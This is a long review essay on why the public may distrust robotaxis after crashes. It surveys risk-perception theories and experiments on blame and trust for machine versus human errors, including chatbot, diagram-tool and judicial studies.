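Most people learn about robotaxi crashes from other people or the news. Kasperson and colleagues describe how scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and friends each pass on some parts of the information and leave out or exaggerate others, and they expect concern to grow with the amount of coverage, public disputes over the facts, drama, and the images people associate with the technology. Some experimental support for this kind of amplification comes from an earlier experiment described by Jagiello and Hills (2018), in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain and the risk became amplified.

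The public reaction can then do more damage than the accident. Kasperson and colleagues write that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would probably kill no one, yet it devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power. The reaction can also hurt competitors. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%.

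People can also react too little to a risk. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. Ordinary crashes by human drivers may be another, in which case people will hardly notice the hundreds of injuries that robotaxis prevent.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan apply these ideas to driverless cars in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017). Every major news outlet covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, but none of the other 40,200 US traffic deaths that year received such wide coverage. (Autopilot is driver assistance, so this car wasn't driverless either.) They argue that such coverage raises perceived risk because people judge a danger to be greater when examples come easily to mind and when it provokes a strong emotion. They expected even bigger reactions the first time a driverless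 car killed a pedestrian or a child, or two driverless cars collided. These cases all involve novelty or a sympathetic victim, but not necessarily an easy error.

Uneven coverage could make people distrust driverless cars even if they reacted the same way to every crash they heard about. Human drivers would be expected to have 1,024 injury crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, about 5.6 times Waymo's 183. If people judged danger by the number of crash reports they saw, about 5.6 times as many reports per crash would be enough to make Waymo look as dangerous as human drivers.

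Social amplification can fit almost any outcome, which is its weakness. Kasperson and colleagues call it a framework rather than a finished theory, and leave open whether it will ever predict which events provoke a reaction. Shariff and colleagues' commentary offers arguments but no new data on this question.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a person. The paper reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. Some forecast how well business students had done, using data from their applications, and others forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. In four of the studies, participants first saw the model's results, a human's results, both or neither, and then chose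 which forecaster would determine their cash bonus.

Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the students and 90–97% larger on the states. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, while seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Participants who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it outperform the human.

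Participants in every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, so the data don't support one possible explanation, that people want a forecaster with a chance of being perfect. Participants did expect far too much of the model. In the largest study, those who had seen no results thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

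In its simplest form, algorithm aversion implies that any visible failure by a driverless car reduces trust, whether the situation was easy or hard. Dietvorst and colleagues did not compare different kinds of mistake, so their results can't show whether errors in easy situations reduce trust more. One exploratory result suggests they might, because participants thought the model was better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes. If people believe the same of driverless cars, an obvious mistake would be especially surprising.

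There are several reasons to be careful about applying these results to robotaxis:

- The model's advantage was smaller. At most, the humans made about twice as much error, and Dietvorst and colleagues assume that a large enough advantage would win people over. They did not test an algorithm that was many times better.
- The model's mistakes were constantly on view. In the first study, its forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentile points, and participants got feedback after each one. A passenger can take hundreds of robotaxi rides without a crash. Algorithm aversion should therefore be weaker among regular riders than among people who know the cars mainly from reports of their failures.
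- Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another person's forecast instead of their own. This comparison is between separate studies, so it is only suggestive, but a robotaxi that replaces a taxi driver may meet less resistance than a private car that replaces its owner's driving.

In a follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Passengers might likewise forgive more of a driverless car's mistakes if they had some say in how it drives.

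### Betrayal aversion

People may particularly dislike being harmed by something that is supposed to protect them. Andrew Gershoff and Jonathan Koehler tested this with airbags, in an experiment described by Newsday. Participants chose between a car with a 2% risk of death in a crash and a car with a 1% risk plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag would kill them. Most chose the first car, although it was nearly twice as dangerous. When participants learned that the extra 0.01% came from other factors that might increase the airbag's force, most chose the safer car.

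This choice implies a weight like the *w* used for easy errors. If a death caused by the airbag counts *w* times as much as any other, the two cars are equally bad when

1 + 0.01*w* = 2, so *w* = 100.

Anyone who preferred the first car was acting as though a death from the airbag was more than 100 times as bad as another crash death. This result makes the break-even weights of 9 to 71 for Waymo's easy errors look less absurd. But the choice was hypothetical and involved tiny probabilities, and participants may have rejected death by airbag without weighing how likely it was. They might have answered the same way if the airbag's risk had been ten times smaller, which would imply a weight of 1,000.

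Not everyone reacts like this. In a survey of 888 US residents in March 2021, Alsharawy, Dwibedi, Aimone and colleagues found that more than a third were averse to betrayal by a vaccine. Their aversion lowered acceptance of the vaccine by 8–26%, depending on who was responsible for the risk. A message that otherwise worked well did not reduce the aversion.

Companies promote driverless cars as safer than human drivers, so a crash caused by the car could feel like a betrayal. Passengers should feel this most, because they entrusted themselves to the car. Dread implies the opposite, because it makes harm to unwilling bystanders feel worse. Betrayal aversion should also depend on whether the car did harm by acting or by failing to act. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that people minded less when the product failed to act. A car that swerves into someone should therefore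 reduce trust more than one that fails to brake, even if braking would have been easier to get right.

It is debatable whether any of this is irrational. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), Koehler and Gershoff defended the impulse to avoid such products against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had written about how moral rules of thumb can misfire.

"Betrayal aversion" has another meaning. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people were less willing to gamble when the outcome depended on another person's trustworthiness than when it depended on chance, even with identical odds and payoffs. Passengers might therefore prefer software to a human driver if they think of it as closer to chance than to a person, but they might not if they think of the company behind it.

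### Counterfactual thinking

After a crash, people often imagine how it might have gone differently. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, review research indicating that the more an event departs from what people expected, the more readily they think someone could or should have prevented it. They also cite evidence that people blame those who could have prevented a harm, and that a partner's failure does more lasting damage to trust when people hold the partner responsible for it.

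This theory comes closest to Koopman's prediction that people will ask whether they would have avoided the crash themselves. It is easy to think that a person would have braked when a driverless car hits a stopped truck in daylight, but harder to imagine anyone avoiding a pedestrian who steps out too late for a driver to stop. Crashes that a person could easily have avoided should therefore reduce trust the most.

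The predicted effect on trust depends on what people compare the car with. If they compare it with an attentive human driver, failures that such a driver would avoid should damage trust most. If they compare it with an ideal machine, they may also blame it for reacting too slowly in a situation that no human could handle. A related hypothesis is that blame depends on what people believe machines can do.

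Counterfactual thinking could also explain why people give driverless cars so little credit for the crashes they prevent. People can imagine a crash going differently, but when a robotaxi prevents one, the ride is usually uneventful, and few passengers will imagine that a human driver would have hit someone.

### One car's fault read as the whole fleet's

People who see a robotaxi run a red light may conclude that every car in the fleet could do the same, because all of them run the same software, whereas they would usually conclude only that a human driver who did so drives badly. This would be a good reason to judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's. The law may follow similar reasoning. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, expect liability to shift largely from a driver's miscalculation or inattention to the design of the automated system.

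Inferring more failures from one is sound if the cars share the fault and the situation is likely to recur. Waymo's recall over construction zones covered thousands of cars, not just those that had entered a construction zone. Large fleets also meet rare situations often. Waymo added about 51 million rider-only miles between its last two data releases. A situation that arises once in a million miles would have come up about 51 times, and software that mishandles it one time in ten would have failed about five times. Shared software can also make many cars fail at once, whereas human drivers' mistakes are usually spread out. Some of Waymo's cars failed together when San Francisco's traffic signals lost power.

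But a shared fault is weak evidence that the fleet is unsafe overall, because the crash rate already includes the faults the cars have had so far. One more injury crash would raise Waymo's total only from 183 to 184. Worrying about serious crashes is more reasonable, because they are so rare that one or two more would noticeably change the rate. A major software update can also introduce new faults, which makes old mileage a less reliable guide.

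Extending the inference to other companies is also risky. Someone who judged Waymo by Cruise's crash record would have been badly wrong, like the shoppers who stopped buying uncontaminated cheese.

People may also underestimate how much human drivers have in common. A crash caused by a driver looking at a phone is evidence about everyone who drives while looking at a phone. A company can also correct a software fault across its fleet, whereas a driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. If the public thinks the same about driverless cars, it may expect faults to persist after the company has fixed them. For this reason, Shariff and colleagues recommend that companies be open about improvements and present the cars as "being perfected, not as being perfect".

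### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most on whether the accident mix matters. In the simplest form of algorithm aversion, people lose trust in a machine after any visible error. Rachlinski and Wistrich list other biases that would have the same effect. People react more strongly to unfamiliar sources of injury, prefer things that seem natural, and may be hostile to corporations. A robotaxi is unfamiliar, artificial and run by a company whatever kind of crash it has. If these biases explain distrust, replacing easily avoided crashes with an equal number of harder-to-avoid ones would not increase trust.

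Such a general penalty could be smaller than one limited to easy errors. It would cancel out the fall in crashes if people counted every Waymo injury crash 5.6 times as heavily as a human one.

The table shows what four of the theories imply for different crashes that cause the same injuries. The ratings are inferences from the theories, not measurements.

| What the driverless car does | Signal value | Algorithm aversion | Betrayal aversion | Counterfactual thinking |
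|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to brake for a stopped truck in daylight | Large loss of trust | Large | Moderate | Large |
| Can't stop for a pedestrian who steps out too late | Small | Large | Moderate | Small |
| Swerves into the next lane for no visible reason | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| Waits at a red light and is hit from behind | Small | Small | Small | Small |

All four theories imply little loss of trust when someone drives into a waiting robotaxi, and these rear-end collisions are probably the largest group of Waymo's injury crashes. Social amplification has no column because the loss of trust would depend on the coverage. For example, a dramatic video of a crash that wasn't the car's fault could reduce trust more than an unfilmed error on an easy task.

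### Observations that would tell them apart

The most useful experiment would show people an easy or a difficult crash, with either a human or a machine driving, and keep the injuries the same. Suppose trust in a human driver falls by 1 point after a difficult crash and 2 after an easy one. If the figures for a machine are 2 and 3, people penalize machines more than humans, but by the same amount for both kinds of crash. If they are 1 and 4, people penalize machines more only for easy crashes. The easy-errors explanation requires something like the second pattern, unless people ignore the number of crashes.

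Researchers could test the fleet-wide inference by attributing the same collision to software on every car, to a damaged sensor on one car, or to a fault that the company has since fixed. If people make this inference, trust should fall most when every car still has the fault. Counterfactual thinking gives no reason to expect a difference, since a human driver would have stopped in all three cases. Asking about other companies' cars would show whether people extend the inference further than the evidence justifies.

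Changes in trust over time could also help tell these explanations apart. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, the penalty should shrink as robotaxis become ordinary, even if their crashes stay the same. If easy errors are the problem, familiarity alone should help less, and trust should recover when those errors become rarer. Researchers would have to compare incidents with similar news coverage, or they could mistake the effect of a widely shared video for the effect of the error in it.

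## Experiments on easy and difficult errors

The easy-errors hypothesis is that people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they find easy than when it fails at something they find hard, even if both failures do the same harm. Psychologists tested it on automated aids long before robotaxis carried passengers, and researchers have since tested it on chatbots, a diagram-drawing tool and fictional car crashes. Easy errors usually seem worse to people, but it is much less clear that people hold them against machines more than against humans.

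### An aid that misses easy targets

In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson asked participants to detect targets with an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Participants who saw the easy misses trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They became readier to report a target on weak evidence (a lower "decision criterion" in signal detection), and their loss of trust made them perform worse overall.

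The second experiment added false alarms, in which the aid reported a target that wasn't there. The aid made mistakes either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy ones, and again the easy errors did additional damage. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. In a car, a miss would be failing to brake for a stopped truck, and a false alarm would be phantom braking. This result suggests that both could reduce trust. But *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which misses and false alarms affected people's use of an aid differently.

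One reason failures on easy trials reduce trust on difficult ones may be that people think of a machine's competence as a single quantity. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024) found a similar effect in a simulated driving study with 232 participants. The car drove identically in every condition, but participants rated its driving ability lower when it gave wrong explanations of its driving. An obvious mistake about something else could therefore reduce people's trust in a driverless car's driving.

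Participants in Madhavan and colleagues' task could overrule the aid on every trial, whereas a robotaxi passenger mostly decides whether to rely on the car before getting in.

### Noticing an error and punishing it

An easy error might reduce trust more than a difficult one just because more people notice it. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed participants 30 sentences, each labelled as describing a jacket or a laptop. Some were easy to classify, such as a sentence asking for lots of pockets and a hood. Others were difficult or impossible, such as a sentence about buying a new cheap one. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and, at the end, estimated how many labels had been correct.

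In three of the groups, with 45 people each, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, so the true accuracy was 73% in each. These groups differed only in which labels were wrong.

| Sentences with the 8 wrong labels | Labels participants agreed with | Accuracy they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible | 86% | 78% |

Easy errors made the labels seem less accurate, as the hypothesis predicts. But the agreement rates in the middle column can account for the whole difference. Participants who saw easy errors agreed with 64% of the labels and estimated that 66% were right, so they seem to have counted the mistakes they noticed. If they had also given each easy mistake extra weight, their estimate should have fallen well below 64%. The easy and difficult groups did not differ significantly when they rated the labelling from "very poor" to "excellent". Participants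 didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels.

Everyone involved notices a crash, so this effect shouldn't make people react more strongly to a crash that was easy to avoid than to one that was hard to avoid. It may matter for smaller mistakes. Any passenger will notice a robotaxi that sits at a green light, but few will notice one that misjudges a tricky merge by half a second.

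### Why an easy failure seems so informative

People may learn more from a mistake on an easy task than from one on a hard task, even when they notice every mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI by "human projection", the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the machine.

In an invented example, a driver is equally likely to be good or bad. A good driver fails an easy task 1% of the time and a hard task 40% of the time, while a bad driver fails the easy task 20% of the time and the hard task 70% of the time. If the driver fails the hard task, the probability that they are bad rises from 50% to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.40) = 64%. If they fail the easy task instead, it rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) = 95%.

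This reasoning is sensible for people, but it goes wrong when different tasks are hard for a machine. For example, Waymo's cars could drive onto flooded roads, but it would be a mistake to infer that they must be terrible at intersections, where their injury crashes are 96% below the human benchmark.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with school math problems. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, had solved a hard problem. They then learned how the same solver had done on a different problem and estimated again. The experiment used a version of ChatGPT from August 2023, which is long out of date, but it was about what people inferred from ChatGPT's mistakes.

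An easy failure lowered people's estimates more than a hard failure did, for both kinds of solver. The fitted slopes imply that failing the easiest problem in the experiment lowered estimates more than failing the hardest, by about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 for a person. Only 114 people saw a human fail, so the gap between 5 and 11 could be chance. But the results don't support the idea that people penalize easy failures more when a machine makes them, and if anything they suggest the opposite.

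#### Parents and a chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment in the summer of 2024 with 905 people who had young children or were expecting or trying to have a child. Participants saw real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. The first three answers were good and the last two were useless. Half the participants saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given after misunderstanding the question, and the other half saw useless answers that made less sense. For example, when a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, the more reasonable wrong answer explained where to install the seat, and the less reasonable one discussed brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless.

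The unreasonable mistakes reduced trust 75% more than the reasonable ones did, and reduced estimates of the chatbot's accuracy 80% more. People who had seen unreasonable mistakes were also less likely to use the chatbot. At the end, 39% of them chose a link to it over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them (about 6 people) asked it a question, compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15 people). The link choice is the more reliable result because so few people asked questions.

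This is the best evidence that the kind of error can affect use when the number of errors and the harm stay the same. The stakes were low, though, since a parent who got a useless answer lost a few seconds and could easily look elsewhere.

Projection can also make people trust a machine too much. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, an AI was better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. By the same reasoning, a passenger who has watched a robotaxi handle heavy traffic may assume it can get past a few traffic cones.

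### A test with money at stake

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, came closest to measuring how many ordinary errors one easy error is worth. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams and earned 50 cents whenever it succeeded. For each diagram, the researchers drew a random price. A participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Since the bid determines whether people buy but not what they pay, they do best by bidding what a try is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool has a 50% chance of success and doesn't mind the risk should bid 25 cents.

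People bid less after seeing more errors, an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of error made little difference, with average bids of 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = .16). Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger effect and registered the prediction before collecting data, which makes the null result more credible.

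Two other results favor the hypothesis. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and their ratings changed significantly less favorably after easy errors than after hard ones (p = .036). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers corrected for the many comparisons it made. If the result is replicated, easy errors may matter most to people who know little about the technology, and many of those who distrust robotaxis have probably never ridden in one.

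Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care about whether a machine's abilities match their expectations and how clearly they can see where it will fail. Their tool's easy errors were surprising but followed a simple pattern, and participants saw a summary of the results before bidding. People rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. On this view, passengers could get used to a driverless car that always struggles in heavy fog, but would find it harder to accept a car that drove into one stopped truck in a thousand for no reason they could identify. The researchers expect unclear patterns to reduce reliance more than surprising ones, but they have yet to test this.

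### Blame for simple, novel and complex crashes

None of these experiments involved a crash. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran vignette experiments that varied both the driver and the difficulty of the situation, but they measured blame, not trust.

In the first study, 198 people each read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. The driver was either a human or a machine, and the situation was either complex or simple enough that most people could usually handle it. Participants blamed both kinds of driver more in the simple situations, and blamed the machine more than the human overall.

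The second study, with 317 people and five stories each, added novel situations, which drivers rarely meet and which require some improvisation, such as a stationary vehicle that a car can pass only by illegally crossing the center line. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100 for each story, so the total could reach 500. The average total was 367 in simple situations, 306 in novel ones and 234 in complex ones. Blame differed by about 1.6 standard deviations between simple and complex situations but, judging from the reported test statistics, by only about 0.3 between machines and humans overall.

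People blame a driver much more for failing at something easy. But they judge human drivers this way too, so the easy-errors explanation works only if people are especially hard on machines or ignore the number of crashes.

Franklin and colleagues found no sign of this. Machines clearly received extra blame in the novel and complex situations, but the result for the simple ones was inconclusive. With only about 53 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, and blame in simple situations was already high, which left less room for an increase. Even so, the pattern doesn't fit the theory, which predicts the largest gap in simple situations.

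The sample came from an online work platform and did not represent the public. The stories also differed in more than difficulty, because a complex situation usually contains other people or events that might share the blame. This shared blame may explain some of the fall from 367 to 234.

Participants said their own driving experience had influenced their judgments, which fits Koopman's prediction that people ask whether they would have avoided the crash. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) also says that people judge a car against their own ability, and cites evidence that errors by the car reduce trust more than problems caused by other drivers or the road.

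### Forgiving machines for what they do badly

Zhang and colleagues object that "difficulty" is too crude a variable. A situation can be hard because it demands a fast reaction, or because it takes experience to anticipate danger. People tend to think machines are better at the first and humans at the second. Their "capability hypothesis" is that people blame a machine more for failing at what they expect machines to do well than for failing at what they think humans do better.

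The idea came from an unexpected result in their first experiment, in which 206 people imagined being a passenger in six incidents, including one in which a child runs out from between parked cars. Half were told that an experienced human was driving and half that a computer system was, each with "an impeccable safety record". Participants blamed the computer more in five of the incidents but blamed the human more in the sixth, which involved a stopped bus. The researchers guessed that people expect a human driver to realize that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road.

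Blame also depended on severity, with participants blaming the computer more than the human after a collision but not after a near miss. If that holds on real streets, a robotaxi that behaves oddly but hits nothing should attract less extra blame than one that crashes.

In the second experiment, 200 people judged four incidents, each of which had two versions, one giving the driver a stronger warning than the other. In the stronger version of one incident, a pedestrian at the curb faces the road, looks both ways and steps out. In the weaker version, the pedestrian faces away from the road and steps backward into it. In two of the other incidents, the stronger warnings were two pedestrians quarreling rather than chatting pleasantly, and a stopped bus rather than a stopped truck.

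Participants blamed the human more than the computer when warnings were strong, and the computer more when warnings were weak. The capability hypothesis predicts this interaction, but the effect was small (p = .032, about 2% of the variance in blame). The interaction was larger for trust, accounting for about 7% of the variance. Participants trusted the human more than the computer after weak warnings, and strong warnings narrowed that gap without reversing it.

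A strong warning makes a crash easier for an attentive driver to avoid, so strong-warning crashes are closer to easy errors. People judged the computer more favorably relative to the human in these crashes. Together with Franklin and colleagues' result for simple situations, this makes it harder to argue that people judge machines most harshly when they fail where a person would have coped.

### Where the two hypotheses conflict

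The easy-errors hypothesis and the capability hypothesis make the same prediction for many crashes. If a driverless car hits a stopped truck in daylight, both predict a large loss of trust, because avoiding the truck is easy for humans and depends on seeing and braking, which people expect machines to do well.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about errors of interpretation. Suppose a car drives past two people arguing heatedly at the curb and one steps into its path, or it drives into an emergency scene that any person would have recognized, as some robotaxis have done. The easy-errors hypothesis predicts a severe reaction because a person would have understood the situation. The capability hypothesis predicts some leniency if the public thinks computers are poor at reading such scenes.

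Franklin and colleagues expected people to blame machines less than humans in novel situations, because humans improvise better. Participants did rate these situations as harder for a machine, yet they still blamed the machine more, which is a problem for the capability hypothesis. The evidence for that hypothesis therefore comes mainly from one reversed scenario and one small interaction, both from the same research group.

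#### Blame and trust

Part of the conflict may come from treating blame as a substitute for trust. Blame concerns whether the driver should have done better, while trust depends on what the driver is likely to do next. If people think a machine can't tell when a pedestrian is about to step out, they may not blame it for hitting one, but they have good reason not to trust it near pedestrians. This account fits Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, in which, after strong warnings, participants blamed the human more and still trusted the human more.

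In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, people who blamed the computer more tended to trust it less (correlations between −0.31 and −0.49). Trust after the incident was more closely related to how participants had felt about driverless cars at the start (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6). For human drivers, the corresponding correlations were at most 0.29, which suggests that people judged the human more on the incident itself. Blame was almost unrelated to prior attitudes.

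This correlation doesn't show that crashes barely affect trust in driverless cars. If every participant's trust had fallen by three points, those who began with the most trust would still have ended with the most, and the correlation would have stayed high. The figures do show that a vignette experiment can produce a large difference in blame without measuring how far trust would fall. In Franklin and colleagues' second study, participants with more trust in driverless cars blamed them slightly more.

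Trust ratings are an imperfect guide to behavior. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two experiments in which people's trust in an automated aid correlated only weakly with whether they followed its recommendations.

#### One story and repeated use

Madhavan and colleagues' participants used the aid repeatedly, while people in vignette experiments read about one crash at a time and never see the car drive well. Trust can recover with use. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, studied how trust changes in a simulated X-ray task, telling participants that their adviser was an AI, an expert or a novice. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, in *Imperfect Automation Schema*, describe trust dropping after a failure and slowly returning as the adviser gives correct answers. The drop and recovery look the same for human and AI advisers, but trust in the AI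 stays lower throughout.

If trust in robotaxis follows this pattern, a vignette experiment measures trust near its lowest point. That may be realistic for people who never ride, but not for regular riders.

Repeated exposure alone can't resolve the conflict, because the studies that used it had conflicting results. In Madhavan and colleagues' detection task, easy errors reduced trust, but in Anthis and colleagues' study, they had no significant effect on bids after ten demonstrations. Hard errors can also reduce trust. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed the aid less on harder problems because it was less reliable there and they trusted it less.

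Clarity about the tool's limits is a more plausible explanation. Anthis and colleagues' participants could see which diagrams the tool failed on. Madhavan and colleagues concluded that operators should get specific information about an aid's limits so that they could judge when it was more accurate than they were. If clear limits reduce the trust lost through easy errors, a company might lose less trust by explaining exactly which situations its cars mishandle than by saying only that the cars are safe on average.

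#### Changing expectations

People's expectations of machines have changed since 2006, and they vary with the task. In 2021, participants in a study by Franklin and colleagues thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving than when a human was. In late 2023, participants in a study by Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a math problem and a random person 64%.

According to the capability hypothesis, people should become less forgiving as they expect more of driverless cars. Once they believe that robotaxis can predict what pedestrians will do, hitting a pedestrian who gave plenty of warning will seem as bad as hitting a stopped truck. Companies might then get less sympathy for each remaining error as their cars improve. But familiarity with AI could also help the companies. If Anthis and colleagues' exploratory result is right, people who follow AI more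 closely are less troubled by easy errors, perhaps because they already know that AI can be excellent at hard tasks and poor at simple ones.

These experiments each recorded opinion at one time, so they can't show which effect is stronger. Researchers could find out by giving Zhang and colleagues' stories to new participants every few years, in cities with and without robotaxis.

### How much worse is an easy error?

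Two of the experiments allow a rough estimate of the weight *w*, the number of ordinary errors that reduce trust as much as one easy error. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, going from one error to five lowered the average bid by 6 cents, or 1.5 cents per error. Participants saw three errors on average, and easy errors lowered bids by about 1 cent more than the same number of hard ones, or a third of a cent per error. A hard error therefore lowered bids by about 1.33 cents and an easy one by about 1.67, so *w* was about 1.25. Allowing for sampling error, it could be below 1 or as high as about 3.

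Anthis and colleagues had planned to test directly whether easy errors were as damaging as two additional hard errors, with a tolerance of 5 cents. But two additional errors made a difference of only about 3 cents, so the tolerance was too wide for the test to be very informative.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment, an unreasonable mistake reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy 1.8 times as much as a reasonable one did. Since the estimates were percentages, this ratio is more meaningful than a ratio of blame scores would be.

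Both figures are far below the 9 to 71 needed for easy errors to cancel out Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. But they come from experiments on diagrams and parenting advice, and weights may be much larger when people can get hurt. Kaufman and Kirsh found that greater potential harm made errors more damaging in their driving simulation, and the airbag experiment implied a weight above 100 for a death caused by a safety device. Participants in both AI experiments also saw both successes and failures, while the public rarely sees the crashes that robotaxis avoid.

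Asking people to choose between two robotaxi fleets would measure the weight for crashes directly. Suppose the first fleet has 12 ordinary injury crashes and 8 easy errors over some distance, and the second has 30 ordinary injury crashes and no easy errors over the same distance. Someone who finds the two equally acceptable has a weight of (30 − 12)/8 = 2.25. Someone with a weight of 9 would prefer the second fleet even if it had 80 ordinary injury crashes.

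## Experiments comparing blame for a machine and a human in the same crash

If people blame a machine more than a human for the same crash, some distrust of driverless cars would remain whatever kinds of crash the cars had. Franklin and colleagues found a small gap of this kind overall. Other researchers have since looked for it among judges, in manoeuvres that bend or break traffic rules, and in cases where a human and a machine both contribute to the harm. Most found that people judged the machine more harshly, though not in every kind of comparison.

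### Sitting judges and a struck pedestrian

Rachlinski and Wistrich recruited 967 trial judges for two experiments at judicial education conferences in the United States and Canada. They are confident that over 90% of the judges in the room responded, so the results don't come only from judges interested in technology.

In both experiments, a taxi hits a pedestrian after a flash of light off a mirrored building makes the road look clear. Some judges read that the flash had fooled a human driver, and others that it had fooled a self-driving car's sensors. The same company owned the taxi in both versions, so general hostility to corporations can't easily explain a difference. The judges also read that the company's self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

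In the experiment on fault, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio divided responsibility between the taxi and the pedestrian, who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, they gave the self-driving taxi 52% of the fault and the human-driven taxi 43%. In those states, a pedestrian who is more at fault than the taxi gets no compensation. Under that rule, 67% of the judges would have awarded her some money if the taxi drove itself, compared with 51% if a person drove it.

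Based on the reported test statistic, the 9-point gap is about 0.37 standard deviations. That is close to the gap of roughly 0.3 in Franklin and colleagues' online sample, so judges don't seem to be much more even-handed than other people.

The size of the gap also depends on who the human driver is. In Minnesota and Texas, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave the human driver one of three names. Judges assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. They assigned 52% to the self-driving taxi, which was significantly more than to Brad or DeShawn but not significantly more than to Bonnie.

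In the experiment on damages, 436 other judges set compensation for a pedestrian's pain and suffering. The company had already accepted full liability and the injuries were identical, so whether a person was driving shouldn't have affected the award. The average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both cases. The clearest difference was at the bottom of the range, where nine judges awarded nothing when the taxi drove itself, compared with 21 when a person drove. An analysis that reduced the influence of very large awards still found a significant difference (p = .007).

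The gap was also concentrated among judges who identified as Republicans, who awarded an average of $365,000 against the machine and $172,000 against the human. Democrats' awards averaged $430,000 and $409,000. This political difference did not appear in the experiment on fault, so it may not be reliable.

#### A penalty in dollars

Awards of money are more useful than blame ratings for estimating the size of a penalty, because dollar amounts can be compared as ratios. The pedestrian was 67/51 = 1.31 times as likely to recover something from the self-driving taxi, and the average award was 330/256 = 1.29 times as large. Multiplying the two gives a cost per crash about 1.7 times as high when a machine is driving. This figure is rough because it combines different judges and cases and ignores any difference in the share of damages the company would pay.

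A uniform penalty would have to multiply the cost per crash by about 5.6 to cancel out Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. At 1.7 times, a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would still pay about 70% less than human drivers. Courts alone would therefore be unlikely to cancel out the benefit unless they treated machines much more harshly than these judges did.

Rachlinski and Wistrich attribute both results to bias, but concede that the difference in fault might be reasonable. A human driver can cause a serious crash through a moment's inattention, while a machine may fail because a team of engineers tested it badly. The difference in damages is harder to defend, because compensation should depend on the injury. Judges may have imagined that the self-driving taxi hit the pedestrian harder, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, or they may have let their view of the company's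 fault affect the award.

Neither result shows that easily avoided errors draw extra blame. The flash was sudden and unpredictable, so an attentive driver might well have hit the pedestrian too. Rachlinski and Wistrich say it is debatable whether they would have found the same gap if the driver could have foreseen the problem.

### Crossing the line to avoid an obstacle

Human drivers often leave their lane to let an ambulance through or to get around a fallen branch. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, reports mixed results from three 2026 experiments in which UK residents judged vehicles that left their lane for such reasons or stayed in it.

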